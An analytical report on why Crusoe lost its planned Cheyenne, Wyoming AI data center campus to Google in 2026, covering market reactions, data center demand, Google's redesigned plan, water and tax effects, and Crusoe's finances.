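| 11 June | Bloomberg reports that Google is finalizing a deal | Up 5.5%, to $248.88 | Nasdaq up 2.5% |
| 5 November | Google confirms a $17 billion investment | Down 16.4%, to $167.52 | AI shares down generally |

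Anyone using Bloom's share price to judge the campus would have concluded in November that Google had canceled it.

### The case that demand was weakening

Rich Privorotsky, a partner at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, argued in a note quoted by 龙 that the market depended so much on AI spending that even isolated delays or changes of priority could make investors revisit their assumptions about future demand. Investors were also vulnerable to bad news. By his figures, their total exposure was higher than it had been 99% of the time in the previous five years, and many had borrowed to buy. When prices fall, people who invest with borrowed money may have to sell, which pushes prices down further.

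He also set out why demand might disappoint. Existing hardware may already handle many of the tasks businesses will pay for, and cheaper models running on local machines could take work from large data centers. Demand would still grow in that case, but later than share prices implied. The optimistic view was that AI use would spread so widely that the world would need more of everything, including data centers, memory chips and power.

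Other events in 2026 could be made to fit the pessimistic view. OpenAI had turned down extra space at Abilene a few months before the Wyoming pause. A week before the pause, Google's parent company said it was raising $80 billion to help pay for its AI investments, according to WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Tuesday 6/2/2026* (2026). A company that needs that much outside money might become choosier about new sites, and if it did, it would probably drop the sites it had not signed for first. A fall in demand would therefore probably appear early on as halts at sites like Cheyenne.

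A change of developer would look the same, and Privorotsky did not claim to know which had happened. He cautioned against drawing broad conclusions from the case because the project was at an early stage and the customer was unknown. His main point was that the market had become fragile. Bloom's fall may support that, but investors can lose confidence in future demand even if no customer has changed its plans.

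The customer's own behavior was better evidence, and it suggested that demand had not weakened. Between May and the end of June, the customer added to its refundable advances to Black Hills. A company that had decided it needed less computing would have had good reason to ask for that money back.

Even if Google had pulled out of Cheyenne, that would not have shown that it wanted less computing, because a customer can cancel one site and send the same chips to another. Another customer can also lease the space, as Microsoft did at Abilene. Nor would keeping a campus show that a company's demand was strong, since it could drop two others without announcing it. To measure demand, an analyst would need a company's total orders and leases, and companies rarely publish enough detail to connect those totals to particular sites.

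### The case that only Crusoe was in trouble

Google kept the land and the power suppliers and changed the developer, as it would have if it was unhappy with Crusoe but still needed the capacity. Torrence and colleagues described technology companies as "desperate" for more computing. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, also said that demand had never been stronger, but he was announcing his company's sales at the time and would almost certainly have said so regardless.

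This explanation fits Cheyenne much better than weaker demand does, but it doesn't establish that demand was strong everywhere. Cheyenne had local approvals, a nearby gas pipeline and power equipment on order, a combination few sites can offer. Google might have kept a site that good even while cutting back elsewhere.

A 2025 delay in Denton, Texas, is a useful comparison because construction clearly went wrong but the customer stayed. The developer, Core Scientific, was preparing the site for the neocloud CoreWeave, which planned to supply OpenAI with about 260 MW of computing there. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how the schedule slipped. Core Scientific at first expected to begin handing over space to CoreWeave by mid-2025. It then ran into permit problems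 and had to redesign equipment for a new generation of Nvidia chips, and later reported delays from weather and construction. Satellite images from late October 2025 showed several buildings without the chillers that remove heat from the chips.

Rain and wind alone delayed work by about 60 days because contractors could not pour concrete, according to 龙, who cites the Wall Street Journal. CoreWeave made matters worse by explaining the delay badly. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told analysts on 10 November that the problem affected one data center. The finance chief corrected him, saying it affected one data center supplier, which could mean several sites. Intrator repeated his original version on television the next day, and the shares fell 16.3%. Over six weeks, CoreWeave lost $33 billion, or 46%, of its market value.

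But CoreWeave's customers still wanted computing capacity. Its backlog of signed contracts nearly doubled in the reported quarter, to $55.6 billion. Investors had good reason to sell anyway, because CoreWeave had borrowed heavily at high interest rates to buy chips, which earn nothing until they are installed in a working data center.

Denton and Cheyenne differ mostly in their contracts. CoreWeave had committed to Denton and had little choice but to wait, while Google had signed nothing with Crusoe and was free to change developers. In both cases, the project ran into difficulty while the customer still wanted the computing, and shareholders initially had trouble finding out what was wrong.

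### Too many projects and too few customers

Most planned data centers can be canceled even when demand is strong. Carson Kearl, the Enverus analyst, told Jean that many "Crusoe-like developers" had announced very large projects, and that most had no publicly disclosed tenants. He thought this was because "they don't have them, period." He expected as many as 80% to 85% of the projects under discussion across the country to be canceled.

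Kearl's reason was the limited supply of chips between now and about 2030, since data centers need chips to earn money. If 80% to 85% of the planned capacity disappears for lack of chips, developers must have planned five to nearly seven times as much as the chips could fill. Most of the sites would then fail even if demand were strong, so under Kearl's explanation, many projects could be canceled during a severe shortage of computing.

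His figure is one analyst's forecast, and Jean's article doesn't give the calculation behind it. Cheyenne is also a partial exception to his rule about tenants. Crusoe had no signed customer, but it had a serious prospective one that hadn't been publicly named, so the lack of a named customer does not prove that a site has none.

SemiAnalysis reached a similar conclusion about Texas using a different method. By April 2026, companies had asked the operator of the state's main grid to connect more than 410 GW of large new loads, nearly five times the highest demand the grid has met. Data centers accounted for about 357 GW of the requests, or over 87%. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of this data center demand as "phantom". That is 87% of the data center total, close to Kearl's national estimate.

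But they put less emphasis on chips. They say most projects that fail never had financing, control of the land, equipment on order or an agreement to connect to the grid. One example is a 400 MW campus in Texas that APR Energy announced in June 2025. The company planned to begin the first phase in early 2026 but was still looking for developers and customers, and SemiAnalysis has found no news of it since.

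Cheyenne looks much stronger on these measures. By SemiAnalysis's standards, the campus was a real project, but its developer's position in it was insecure without a lease.

The difference between real and speculative projects also explains a dispute over how much of US data center construction was in trouble. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported estimates from the research firm Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW of data centers to open in the US that year but found only about 5 GW under construction. Other outlets took this to mean that half of the year's data centers faced delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis objects that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. Its forecast of how much capacity hyperscalers in North America would complete for themselves by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% over six months, and its forecast for the space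 that they and others rent changed by less than 5%.

SemiAnalysis's argument about which projects to count is convincing, even though the company sells the forecasts it is defending and its article is scathing about competitors. It estimates that requests for large grid connections across the US total more than 1,000 GW. If 85% of that disappeared, the remaining 150 GW would equal more than 80 campuses the size of the Cheyenne project. A high cancellation rate is therefore a poor guide to how much companies will build unless it comes with a good count of the serious projects.

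Speculative projects can still do damage. Fortune (2025) reported that Alex Davis, who runs the investment firm Disruptive, warned his investors in December 2025 of a "significant financing crisis" among speculative data centers as soon as 2027 or 2028. He objected to a "build it and they will come" approach, in which developers have little connection to the companies that will use their buildings. His warning is notable because he is a major backer of AI companies.

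The losses in such a crisis would fall mainly on developers and their shareholders, since lenders rarely finance a large building without a signed tenant. Torrence and colleagues report that thousands of newcomers, some with little experience, have entered the business, so some of these losses seem likely even if demand keeps growing.

Wyoming had another cancellation in October 2026, when the developer Prometheus dropped its proposal for a data center near Casper (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Prometheus cancels data center proposal near Casper*). Prometheus was still pursuing a second project, in Uinta County, that had already received several county approvals. The cancellation fits Kearl's expectation that many proposals will fail, but a single case can't confirm his percentage. It is even weaker evidence of falling demand, because Prometheus would have had little reason to continue in Uinta County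 if it had stopped believing in the market. A developer may drop one of two sites because the other is further along.

### What Google's spending can show

Google later confirmed a $17 billion investment in Wyoming, so it had not lost interest in Cheyenne. The amount is small for its parent company, Alphabet. Ehsan reports that Alphabet's capital spending, mostly on data centers and their equipment, reached $51.36 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that pace, Alphabet spends $17 billion in about 30 days, although it will spread the Wyoming investment over several years.

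Spending on this scale shows that Alphabet had not cut back in the months after the pause. But companies order chips, turbines and buildings long before they finish paying for them, so part of one quarter's spending reflects decisions made a year or more earlier. If Alphabet's managers had begun to doubt future demand in June, new leases and orders would probably have fallen first, and spending later.

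Revenue is better evidence, because it comes from customers. Google Cloud, which rents computing to other companies, increased its revenue by 103% in the same quarter. Ehsan concludes that the Wyoming campus will serve demand already visible in Google's results. Those results do show demand today, but the first building is not due to open until 2028.

Some of today's demand may also be less secure than it looks. Privorotsky called the AI economy increasingly circular, and Davis complained of companies that depend too much on "roundtrip" business, in which money moves between firms that are one another's investors, suppliers and customers. An AI company may pay its cloud bill with money raised from investors, sometimes including the cloud provider. The company does use the computing it pays for, but the provider's revenue will last only as long as investors keep contributing or the company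 finds enough paying users.

In the spring, the fuel cell supplier Bloom expected 2026 revenue of $3.4 billion to $3.8 billion. By November, it expected $4.4 billion to $4.6 billion, about 25% more at the midpoint. Its customers were evidently buying more fuel cells than it had planned for. However, its shares were by then worth about a third less than on the day after Crusoe's exit became public.

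Those investors may have been wrong about Bloom, or they may have been thinking about later profits rather than current demand. High orders show that customers want equipment now, but a share price depends on profits years away. The payoff from Alphabet's spending also depends on future profits. If everything it bought in the third quarter lasted six years, it would need to earn about $8.6 billion a year from those purchases, after running costs, to break even. Google's growth makes that look achievable, but much of the return will depend on what customers will pay for computing around 2030.

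## What became of the site?

Google took over the data center, redesigned it and bought out Crusoe for an undisclosed price. It plans four buildings, with the first opening in early 2028 and the last in 2031. The power suppliers started work at the site in 2026, but Google is not expected to begin putting up buildings until 2027. On 3 December 2026, state officials delayed a decision on leasing 1,700 acres of public land to Google and Tallgrass.

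### Google comes forward

Laramie County's planning director was the first to name Google on the record, telling a hearing in May about a meeting with the company. Google confirmed its role on 30 June in a site plan filed with the county. According to Measured AI, the plan names Google as developer and owner, acting through a subsidiary, Jupiter Star Holdings. On 8 July, the county commissioners told residents that Crusoe had withdrawn, that they were now dealing with Google, and that Project Jade had become Project Tembo.

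The trade press reported the news a week later. *Google Revealed As Customer Behind 2.7GW Data Center Campus Near Cheyenne, Wyoming* (Oladimeji, 2026) credited Cowboy State Daily with the report that Jupiter Star had taken over. ServerNews' headline, *Google призналась, что стоит за проектом гигаваттного ИИ ЦОД в Вайоминге* (2026), describes Google as "admitting" that it was behind the campus, which sounds more dramatic than a routine planning application.

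Jupiter Star probably exists to keep the campus's property, contracts and liabilities in a separate company. Technology companies often use subsidiaries with unfamiliar names to hide their interest in a site while they negotiate, but the June plan didn't hide Google's interest, since it named Google and Jupiter Star in the same sentence. Jupiter Star is unrelated to Project Jupiter, Oracle's campus in New Mexico.

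Google waited another four months to announce the project itself, probably because it wanted the power contracts settled first. Baxtel's data center directory entry, *Google*, dates the start of the company's contract with Black Hills to September. Google announced the project on 5 November, two days after midterm elections in which, according to Udinmwen, voters had turned against data centers.

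### What does the $17 billion cover?

Google called the campus its first data center in Wyoming and a $17 billion investment in the state. Sina's *谷歌将投资170亿美元 在怀俄明州建设其首个数据中心* (2026) attributes the whole sum to Google, but Telecompaper attributes it to the project with Tallgrass, Black Hills, AEP and Related Digital, so the figure could include the partners' spending.

Google's figure almost certainly leaves out most of the spending on power and chips. The three power companies plan to spend about $12.8 billion, and if the figure included that, only about $4 billion would be left for four enormous buildings. Cleanview puts the typical cost of a data center at $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt without chips, so a 1.8 GW one would cost $16 billion to $20 billion. Google's figure is about right for the buildings alone, and the chips would cost much more.

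Crusoe's part of the campus was to cost more than $40 billion for the same 1.8 GW. Crusoe's buildings may have been more expensive, but a gap this large suggests that Crusoe's figure also included some of the computing equipment. The two totals are therefore poor evidence that Google found a cheaper way to build.

### Did Related Digital replace Crusoe?

Related Digital took over at most part of Crusoe's role. It is the data center business of Related Companies, a New York property developer, and like Crusoe it finds sites, arranges power and constructs buildings for technology companies. In October 2025 it broke ground on a separate 302 MW campus in Cheyenne, according to Cheyenne LEADS's *Data Centers in Cheyenne* (2026), a guide from the area's economic development organization.

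Crusoe had planned to finance the buildings with its partners and lease them to a customer. Google will own them and can pay for them without needing a lease to persuade lenders. That leaves Related Digital with the practical side of development, most likely managing design or construction for a fee, though its exact duties are unclear. Under that arrangement, Google would bear more of the risk of delays and cost overruns than it would have as Crusoe's tenant, but it would also have more control over the budget and schedule.

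### What did Google buy from Crusoe?

Crusoe announced on 6 November that Google had acquired its site. It took credit for selecting the site, securing government approvals and developing the power strategy with Tallgrass, including a long-term plan for carbon capture. Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, described the company's contribution as "origination, entitlement, and de-risking", meaning that Crusoe found the project, got permission for it and removed some of the risks.

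The approvals are the clearest of these contributions. The rezoning still applies to the land, but the county's approval of Crusoe's five buildings became less useful once Google drew up a different plan. Crusoe shared the credit for the power strategy with Tallgrass, and other companies signed the main contracts to carry it out. The announcement also mentions "hyperscaler engagement", which overstates exclusive talks that ended without a lease.

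Crusoe probably sold its rights to use the site, along with the approvals and the early site work, but it may not have sold any land. Measured AI found that a Tallgrass subsidiary bought the ranch land under the data center and the power plant in December 2025 and still owned it in August 2026. Google may have a separate agreement with Tallgrass for the land, or Tallgrass may have transferred it after August.

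The price Google paid Crusoe for the site is undisclosed, according to *Google купила у Crusoe площадку Project Jade для ИИ ЦОД* (Авдеев, 2026). Crusoe's bargaining position had probably weakened by the time of the sale, because Google had submitted its own building plan in June and no longer depended on Crusoe's. Google still had good reason to pay something, because a dispute over rights to the site could have delayed a $17 billion project.

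The outcome broadly matches what Bloomberg's source predicted in June, that other companies would buy out Crusoe's interest. Collins had described the buyers more narrowly as "other development partners", which would have pointed to Tallgrass rather than Google. Crusoe ended up with no announced role in the construction.

### How Google changed the plan

Google cut one of the five data center buildings and almost a quarter of the floor area, but planned power demand stayed at 1.8 GW. The table combines county documents that Measured AI quotes with opening dates from the companies and data center trackers.

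| | Crusoe's plan | Google's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Data center buildings | 5 | 4 |
| Total floor area | 4.0 million sq ft | 3.08 million sq ft |
| Peak construction workforce, data center only | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Cooling | Closed loop | Described as air-cooled, with an initial fill of water |
| First building opens | Late 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Last building opens | No published date | 2031 |

Using the same power in less space means about 30% more power per square foot. Google may plan to pack its equipment more tightly, or Crusoe may have designed larger buildings to suit whichever tenant it found.

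Google's site is listed at 716 acres, compared with 600 for Crusoe's, but the campus has not expanded onto new land. The 716 acres are the industrial park's three data center lots. Together with the power plant's 659 acres, they make up the original 1,375.

The capacity figures for the individual buildings are uncertain. Cleanview's *Google Project Tembo* lists the second building at 464 MW and 636,000 square feet. Cleanview lists the same figures for the third building, and 678 MW and 930,000 square feet for the fourth. All three have the same power per square foot, so Cleanview probably divided a campus total among the buildings in proportion to their floor area. If the first building follows the same pattern, the total comes to about 2.07 GW, more than the 1.8 GW in the utility's documents.

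### Will it use less water?

Google's cooling system may be more like Crusoe's than the descriptions suggest. Crusoe planned a closed loop, while Google describes its data center as air-cooled and Udinmwen calls the cooling "zero-water". But in its site plan, as quoted by Measured AI, Google promises "no ongoing water demand for cooling operations" after an initial fill, so the system must contain some water.

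The data center will probably use liquid in a sealed loop to carry heat away from the chips, and fans to cool the liquid with outside air, much as a car's radiator does. This uses far less water than evaporative cooling, but usually more electricity. Cheyenne's climate helps because outside air can cool data centers there for most of the year, according to Cheyenne LEADS.

The amount of water needed for the first fill is still uncertain. New Project Media reported about 2 million gallons for Crusoe's whole data center. Measured AI reports that the same comparison, 20 households' annual use, applied to "each data center". If that meant each building, Crusoe's five would have needed about 10 million gallons and Google's four would need about 8 million. Either amount is small for a project this size, and the loops would need it only once.

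The project's water permits allow much more, up to a combined 620 to 645 million gallons a year, nearly all of it from two wells. One well is for construction, and its permit expires at the end of 2030, before the last data center building is due to open. The other is permanent and can supply 315 million gallons a year, enough for roughly 3,000 households. These figures are limits rather than forecasts, and some of the water may be for making steam at the power plant.

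Measured AI also reports that the campus will use no city water, which supports the earlier account that the cooling loops would draw on deep groundwater. The permanent well may draw from only one of two deep formations, the Lance or the Fox Hills. That partly addresses the neighbors' fear that a well could connect poor-quality water to the shallower Ogallala aquifer, but it doesn't show how pumping will affect water levels over several decades.

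The wells' first annual reports are due on 15 February 2027. They will mostly reflect construction, because neither the data center nor the power plant will be running. Residents will therefore have to wait until at least 2029 for a full year of operating figures. Google has promised to replenish the local watershed, McCollum reported in September (*Google promises to replenish local watershed at open house in Cheyenne*, 2026). Companies usually do this by funding conservation or restoration projects, which may not return water to the aquifer they pump from.

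### Can the first building open in early 2028?

The early 2028 date leaves little room for delay. Baxtel cites press reports that Google could start leveling the ground on a large scale in late 2026 and putting up buildings in 2027. If work on the first building starts in January 2027, Google will have 12 to 15 months to finish it. Crusoe's fastest buildings at Abilene took 12 months, but they had only about 100 MW each. Google's first will be several times larger, so it may open in stages.

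Google also needed new permissions. Crusoe's contractor had given up its stormwater permit in June, and Measured AI had found no replacement permit by August. In September, McCollum published a photograph of a fence at the site with a county notice for a proposed development called Project Tembo. The notice suggests that the county was still reviewing Google's plan eight months after it approved Crusoe's.

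Cleanview expects the rest of the campus to open one building a year from 2029 to 2031, and Laramie County's planning director has also said construction will run to 2031. Enerdata reported that power demand would stop rising by 2030. That is a little early if these dates are right, because the last building, due in 2031, has about a third of the data center space. The 2030 date may come from the power contract rather than the construction schedule.

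Google's date is only a few months after Crusoe's target, which had already slipped, so the change of developer may not have delayed Google much.

### What will the county get?

Google has promised to pay for its power and the infrastructure it needs, and to provide money for local taxes, education and worker training. The taxes will likely be by far the most valuable to the county. Udinmwen reports that they will be worth millions of dollars, while DoNews' *谷歌将在怀俄明州拉勒米县建首座数据中心，投资170亿美元* (2026), a machine-written news summary, puts property taxes alone in the hundreds of millions.

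The larger figure is plausible over several years. Wyoming taxes most commercial property on 9.5% of its value, and local rates total roughly 7% of that amount. The tax on $17 billion of property would be about $110 million a year once everything is built, and would fall as the buildings and equipment lose value.

By comparison, Cheyenne LEADS lists $10.4 million in property taxes from Microsoft, Meta, Related Digital and the local company Lunavi. It gives the period as 2012 to 2015, probably a misprint, since Related Digital did not break ground until 2025. About three-quarters of the money went to schools and the community college. Cheyenne's city government received only 3%, and it may get nothing directly from Google's buildings, which are outside the city.

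Wyoming also gives up some tax revenue, because it exempts qualifying data center equipment and software from sales tax. Google's investment is far above the thresholds Cheyenne LEADS lists for the exemption. If Google spent on chips at the rate Oracle planned for Abilene, they would cost $60 billion, and the state's 4% sales tax on them would be $2.4 billion. Wyoming may be losing less than that, because Google's own chips may cost less and Google might have built in another state without the exemption.

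Walter writes that the investment will create thousands of jobs, and the construction figures support this. According to Measured AI, the data center's workforce will peak at 2,500, and the power plant's will peak separately at 2,740 in early 2028. But most of these jobs will end when construction does. The most recent estimate of permanent jobs, from Tallgrass officials in June, was "more than 100".

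Google was still working out its education and workforce programs when Merzbach (2026) reported on them in *Community perks for $17B Google data centers in Wyoming seen as ‘vague’*. It is unclear whether Google will honor Crusoe and Tallgrass's promise of $2.9 million for affordable housing. As a possible benchmark, Microsoft has donated about $4.7 million to local organizations since 2018, according to Cheyenne LEADS.

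### How have residents and officials responded?

Much of the public anger around Cheyenne is about the number of data centers rather than Google's campus in particular. Cheyenne LEADS's county map, *LC Data Centers 8.4.2026* (2026), shows ten planned sites, including Tembo. In May, one councilman complained that development had "completely outstripped the ability of the county and the city to plan", according to Cowboy State Daily's *Two More Data Centers Possible* (2026). That month, county planners recommended approving a camp for 5,600 workers, the kind of housing that Crusoe and Tallgrass had said they would avoid.

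In September, Cheyenne's city council voted 8 to 2 to annex 1,260 acres for another data center. Jackson (2026) reported in *Data Center Critics Angry As Cheyenne Council OKs Another Data Center Annexation* that critics told the council many people "have totally, completely given up on you". The vote did not concern Google's campus, which is under county jurisdiction. The county's review may matter more than usual because Wyoming can exempt data centers in industrial parks from a state review of their social and economic effects, according to Cheyenne LEADS.

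People living near the campus also have reason to watch the air. The power plant's July permit relies on modeling that puts one-hour nitrogen dioxide levels, including pollution from other sources, at 99.7% of the legal standard. It puts fine particles at 96% of their annual standard, Measured AI reports. Both are within the law, but small errors in the model could hide a violation. The permit requires air monitoring to begin within 180 days of startup and continue for at least three years.

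The latest dispute is about public access to state land. Bleizeffer (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Wyoming state land would be closed to public*, that the state's top elected officials would consider closing 1,700 acres in Laramie County to the public, potentially for 70 years. The companies said they needed exclusive access. Wyoming uses much of its state land to raise money for schools, but usually also lets people hunt and fish there. The officials postponed the decision on 3 December (Bleizeffer, 2026, *Wyoming delays decision on Google, Tallgrass data center lease*).

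The delay probably won't stop Google from building, because all four data centers and the power plant fit inside the industrial park. But the state land is larger than the entire park, and Tallgrass bought at least 640 acres of neighboring ranch land in July. The companies may want a buffer around the campus or room to expand. A 70-year lease would last until about 2096, nearly 50 years after Google's power contract ends.

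## What did losing the project cost Crusoe?

Crusoe lost the chance to build and lease out what would have been its largest campus. Google paid it an undisclosed sum for the site, and it is not known whether Crusoe made or lost money on the project. Even so, by November 2026 Crusoe had more capacity under contract than in June, and investors had valued it at $30.9 billion, about three times its 2025 valuation.

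### Lost income and recovered money

Crusoe never had a lease in Wyoming, so it lost potential income rather than income it was owed. Based on the earlier example of a 300 MW building, six such buildings, enough for 1.8 GW, would leave their owners roughly $450 million to $1.1 billion a year after running costs and loan payments, depending on the rent. Crusoe would probably have shared this with partners, as at Abilene. With a quarter stake, it would have received roughly $110 million to $270 million a year, starting in 2028 at the earliest.

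Crusoe would probably also have earned fees for managing construction. It might have supplied equipment, since it makes electrical components at its factories in Colorado, Oklahoma and Louisiana. Those factories can serve other campuses, so any loss of equipment sales may be temporary.

On the other hand, Crusoe no longer has to help pay for the campus. The owners of six example buildings would need to invest $7.2 billion of their own money, and a quarter of that is $1.8 billion. By July 2026, Crusoe had raised only $2.77 billion in total, according to *AI data center builder Crusoe reportedly raising $3B at $30B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026).

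Google's payment was probably much smaller than the income Crusoe gave up. For illustration, if the payment was 1% of Google's $17 billion investment, Crusoe would have received $170 million once instead of a share of the rent for 15 years. That could still be a good return if Crusoe had spent only tens of millions on engineering, approvals and early site work, but it hasn't disclosed those costs either.

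### What do Crusoe's capacity totals include?

Crusoe's contracted capacity grew by at least 1.1 GW, or 22%, between June and November without Wyoming. That is more than half of the 1.8 GW that a Wyoming lease would have added.

| Date | Contracted | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Not given | 15 GW |
| October 2025 | Not given | Over 45 GW of power |
| June 2026 | 4.9 GW | Over 40 GW |
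| November 2026 | More than 6 GW | Over 40 GW |

The pipeline is a much weaker measure. Crusoe's June definition includes contracted projects, sites where the company is negotiating with tenants, and sites in "advanced development". About 35 GW of the pipeline therefore had no signed customer. The Wyoming campus fitted this definition while the exclusive talks lasted, but it never qualified as contracted. Crusoe has not disclosed how much Wyoming capacity it counted, and losing the site did not visibly change the total, which the company gives only as "over 40 GW".

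Earlier pipeline figures are hard to compare with these. The 15 GW figure comes from Latitude Media's report on Crusoe's December 2024 funding round. Converge Digest described the 45 GW as a "clean-energy power pipeline", so the apparent fall by June 2026 may reflect a change of definition rather than lost projects.

Crusoe will earn money in different ways even from its contracted gigawatts. At Abilene, Oracle pays rent to a venture that Crusoe owns with partners. In Armstrong County, Texas, Google controls the site and Crusoe develops it, presumably for a fee. The total also includes capacity for Crusoe's own cloud service, which brings in more revenue per gigawatt but requires someone to buy the chips.

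The cause of the increase after June is unclear. Crusoe announced its 1 GW campus in Childress, Texas, in July, but its June total very likely already counted that campus, since it included two Texas campuses outside Abilene and one in Missouri. Meta was also already under contract at Childress and at Warrenton, Missouri, according to a June Bloomberg report cited in The Energy Mag's *Crusoe Reportedly in Talks to Raise $3 Billion at About $30 Billion* (2026). The July announcement is therefore poor evidence that a large customer chose Crusoe after the Wyoming pause.

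A cloud contract with the trading firm Jane Street probably explains part of the growth. It is worth about $13 billion over five years, according to *Crusoe Raised Over $3 Billion at a Roughly $30 Billion Valuation* (2026), a HedgeCo Insights article. If cloud deals account for most of the growth, it is weaker evidence that hyperscalers still trust Crusoe with their largest campuses.

### Google's campus in Armstrong County, Texas

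The strongest evidence that Google did not abandon Crusoe is their campus near Claude, about 30 miles southeast of Amarillo, which Crusoe called Goodnight. According to *Google's Goodnight Data Centers* (Trinetti, 2026), the campus will have six buildings totaling 4.2 million square feet, with about 1 GW for computing equipment. Trinetti puts the cost of construction so far at $3.6 billion.

Crusoe applied for local tax relief in August 2024 and work began in May 2025, Cleanview reports. Google announced its plans for the county that November, as part of the $40 billion investment in Texas that The Texas Tribune covered. In June 2026 Crusoe would not tell Bass who the tenant was, but by 6 November it had announced that it was developing the campus for Google. Large customers usually control when a supplier may use their name, so Google was probably willing to be associated with Crusoe even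 after replacing it in Wyoming.

The first building has 485,000 square feet and an estimated cost of $292 million. Its developer planned to finish it in August 2026, according to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025). The sixth is larger, at 805,000 square feet and $500 million, and the department's 2026 page gives a planned completion date of July 2027. In November, Crusoe still described the campus as under construction. Cleanview expects the first phase to be complete in 2027.

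A power shortage could delay the later buildings. Trinetti reports that the campus has approval to draw 525 MW from the grid, about half of what it will need. A proposed 933 MW gas plant could supply much of the rest, but its problems with permits and water are unresolved.

The expansion that The Energy Mag reported in July may be part of what Google and Crusoe had already agreed, rather than new business for Crusoe. New Project Media describes an original plan for seven buildings and 1,030 MW, close to the size of the current project.

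Crusoe also sold this site to Google. It assembled the land between April and October 2025, and Google then took control through a synthetic lease led by Bank of America. In a synthetic lease, a company funded by lenders typically owns the property and leases it to the user, who gets most of the practical benefits of ownership. Crusoe gave up the Texas site but kept the job of developing the campus, whereas in Wyoming it lost both.

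### How have investors and lenders treated Crusoe?

Investors put more money into Crusoe after the Wyoming pause than in its entire history before it. They also valued the company much higher than in 2025, though Crusoe had been seeking a valuation that high before the pause.

| Date | Funding | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Planned to raise about $1 billion | Near $10 billion |
| October 2025 | Initial closing of a $1.375 billion round | Over $10 billion |
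| March 2026 | Seeking a round before a stock market listing | $30 billion to $40 billion |
| July 2026 | In talks to raise about $3 billion | About $30 billion |
| September 2026 | Initial closing of a $3.9 billion round | $30.9 billion |

Bloomberg Law's *AI Data Center Startup Crusoe in Talks for $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) describes the August 2025 plan. Crusoe reportedly told investors then that Google was interested in Wyoming, which was probably true but did not mean Google had committed to the site. In October, Crusoe (2025) announced the initial closing of the round, led by Valor Equity Partners and Mubadala Capital. Anyone who invested partly because of Wyoming still had a large gain on paper a year later.

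Axios (2026) reported the $30 billion to $40 billion valuation range on 25 March, more than two months before the pause. Reuters (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that by 2 July, three weeks after the pause, investors expected a valuation of about $30 billion including the new money. The final figure was near the bottom of the March range. The Wyoming pause may have weakened Crusoe's negotiating position, but companies often start with an ambitious price, and AI shares had also fallen in June.

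The September round was larger than the one discussed in July. *Crusoe raises $3.9bn at a $30.9bn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that Atreides Management led it with Mubadala and Valor, and that Crusoe said it had more investor demand than it could accept. The $30.9 billion valuation includes the $3.9 billion raised, so investors valued the existing business at about $27 billion.

These investors knew what had happened in Wyoming, because Bloomberg had published its account three months earlier. But some had other reasons to support Crusoe. Mubadala and Valor already owned shares, and a higher valuation makes earlier investments look better. Nvidia, another investor, makes chips that Crusoe buys. The research firm SemiAnalysis also invested, so it has a financial interest in a company in the industry it analyzes.

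Crusoe has also continued to borrow. In 2025 it obtained credit facilities of $750 million from Brookfield and $225 million from Upper90, according to IPE Real Assets. On 22 October 2026, Crusoe and Neuberger Specialty Finance announced a $700 million facility for power infrastructure at Crusoe's data centers, so a lender was willing to make a large commitment after Crusoe lost the Wyoming project. But if the loan is secured on generators or other equipment that Neuberger could resell, Neuberger needed less confidence in Crusoe than it would have for an unsecured loan.

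### Did Wyoming damage confidence in Crusoe?

The Wyoming episode probably made some customers more cautious, but it did not cause a general loss of confidence in Crusoe. Torrence and colleagues wrote that it threatened to raise concerns about whether Crusoe could keep its promises to technology companies. Such concerns were reasonable, because a customer had replaced Crusoe, which was also running late at Abilene. A future customer might ask for stronger guarantees or a lower price without outsiders ever knowing.

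The $30.9 billion valuation does not settle the question. Investors can do well if Crusoe's cloud business grows quickly, even if some campuses open late, but a customer leasing a campus mainly needs it to open on time. Google's continued work with Crusoe in Texas is more relevant, although the two companies made that deal before the pause.

Crusoe is also emphasizing Spark more, a line of small data centers that it builds in factories and trucks to places with spare power. Chase Lochmiller, its chief executive, argues that running AI models for users does not require a site as large as Abilene. Small sites would need less local planning and make Crusoe less dependent on a few customers. The Wyoming episode makes their appeal easier to see, but the shift does not look like a reaction to it, because Crusoe had already opened a factory for prefabricated modules in March.

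### Is preparing sites for sale a workable business?

Preparing sites and selling them can be a viable business, and Crusoe has now sold two to Google. A developer that sells early avoids construction overruns and does not have to raise billions of dollars. It can also use the proceeds to start on the next site.

Crusoe planned to construct the Wyoming buildings itself, so the sale doesn't show that its strategy went to plan. The site was also unusually good, and many of Crusoe's others may not attract a buyer. Carson Kearl expects 80% to 85% of projects nationally to fail. If the same share of Crusoe's 35 GW without signed customers failed, 5 to 7 GW would remain. That would still roughly double Crusoe's contracted capacity, but income from the successful sites would have to cover the money spent on the others.

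ServerNews' *Crusoe, застройщик ЦОД OpenAI Stargate, привлекла $3,9 млрд* (2026), summarizing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Crusoe's board was at times unhappy with the company's broad strategy and suggested narrowing it. Lochmiller replied that selling data centers, chips and AI computing together helps Crusoe understand how demand is changing.

### What can outsiders tell about Crusoe's profits?

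Outsiders can estimate some of Crusoe's revenue, but not whether the company is profitable. In September it reported more than $140 billion of contracted value. That is plausible, since 5 GW leased for 15 years at Cipher Mining's rent would bring in about $135 billion. But contracted value normally means revenue over the life of the contracts, before subtracting running costs, chips and loan payments. Some of it may also belong to Crusoe's partners.

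*Crusoe as hyperscaler capacity wholesaler*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, gives internal projections of $11 million in lease revenue from Abilene in 2025 and about $250 million in 2026. These forecasts are secondhand, and it is unclear whether they cover the whole campus or only Crusoe's share. The Jane Street contract averages $2.6 billion a year, about ten times the 2026 figure, so cloud computing could soon produce far more revenue than leasing. Cloud computing could still be less profitable, because chips are expensive and lose value quickly.

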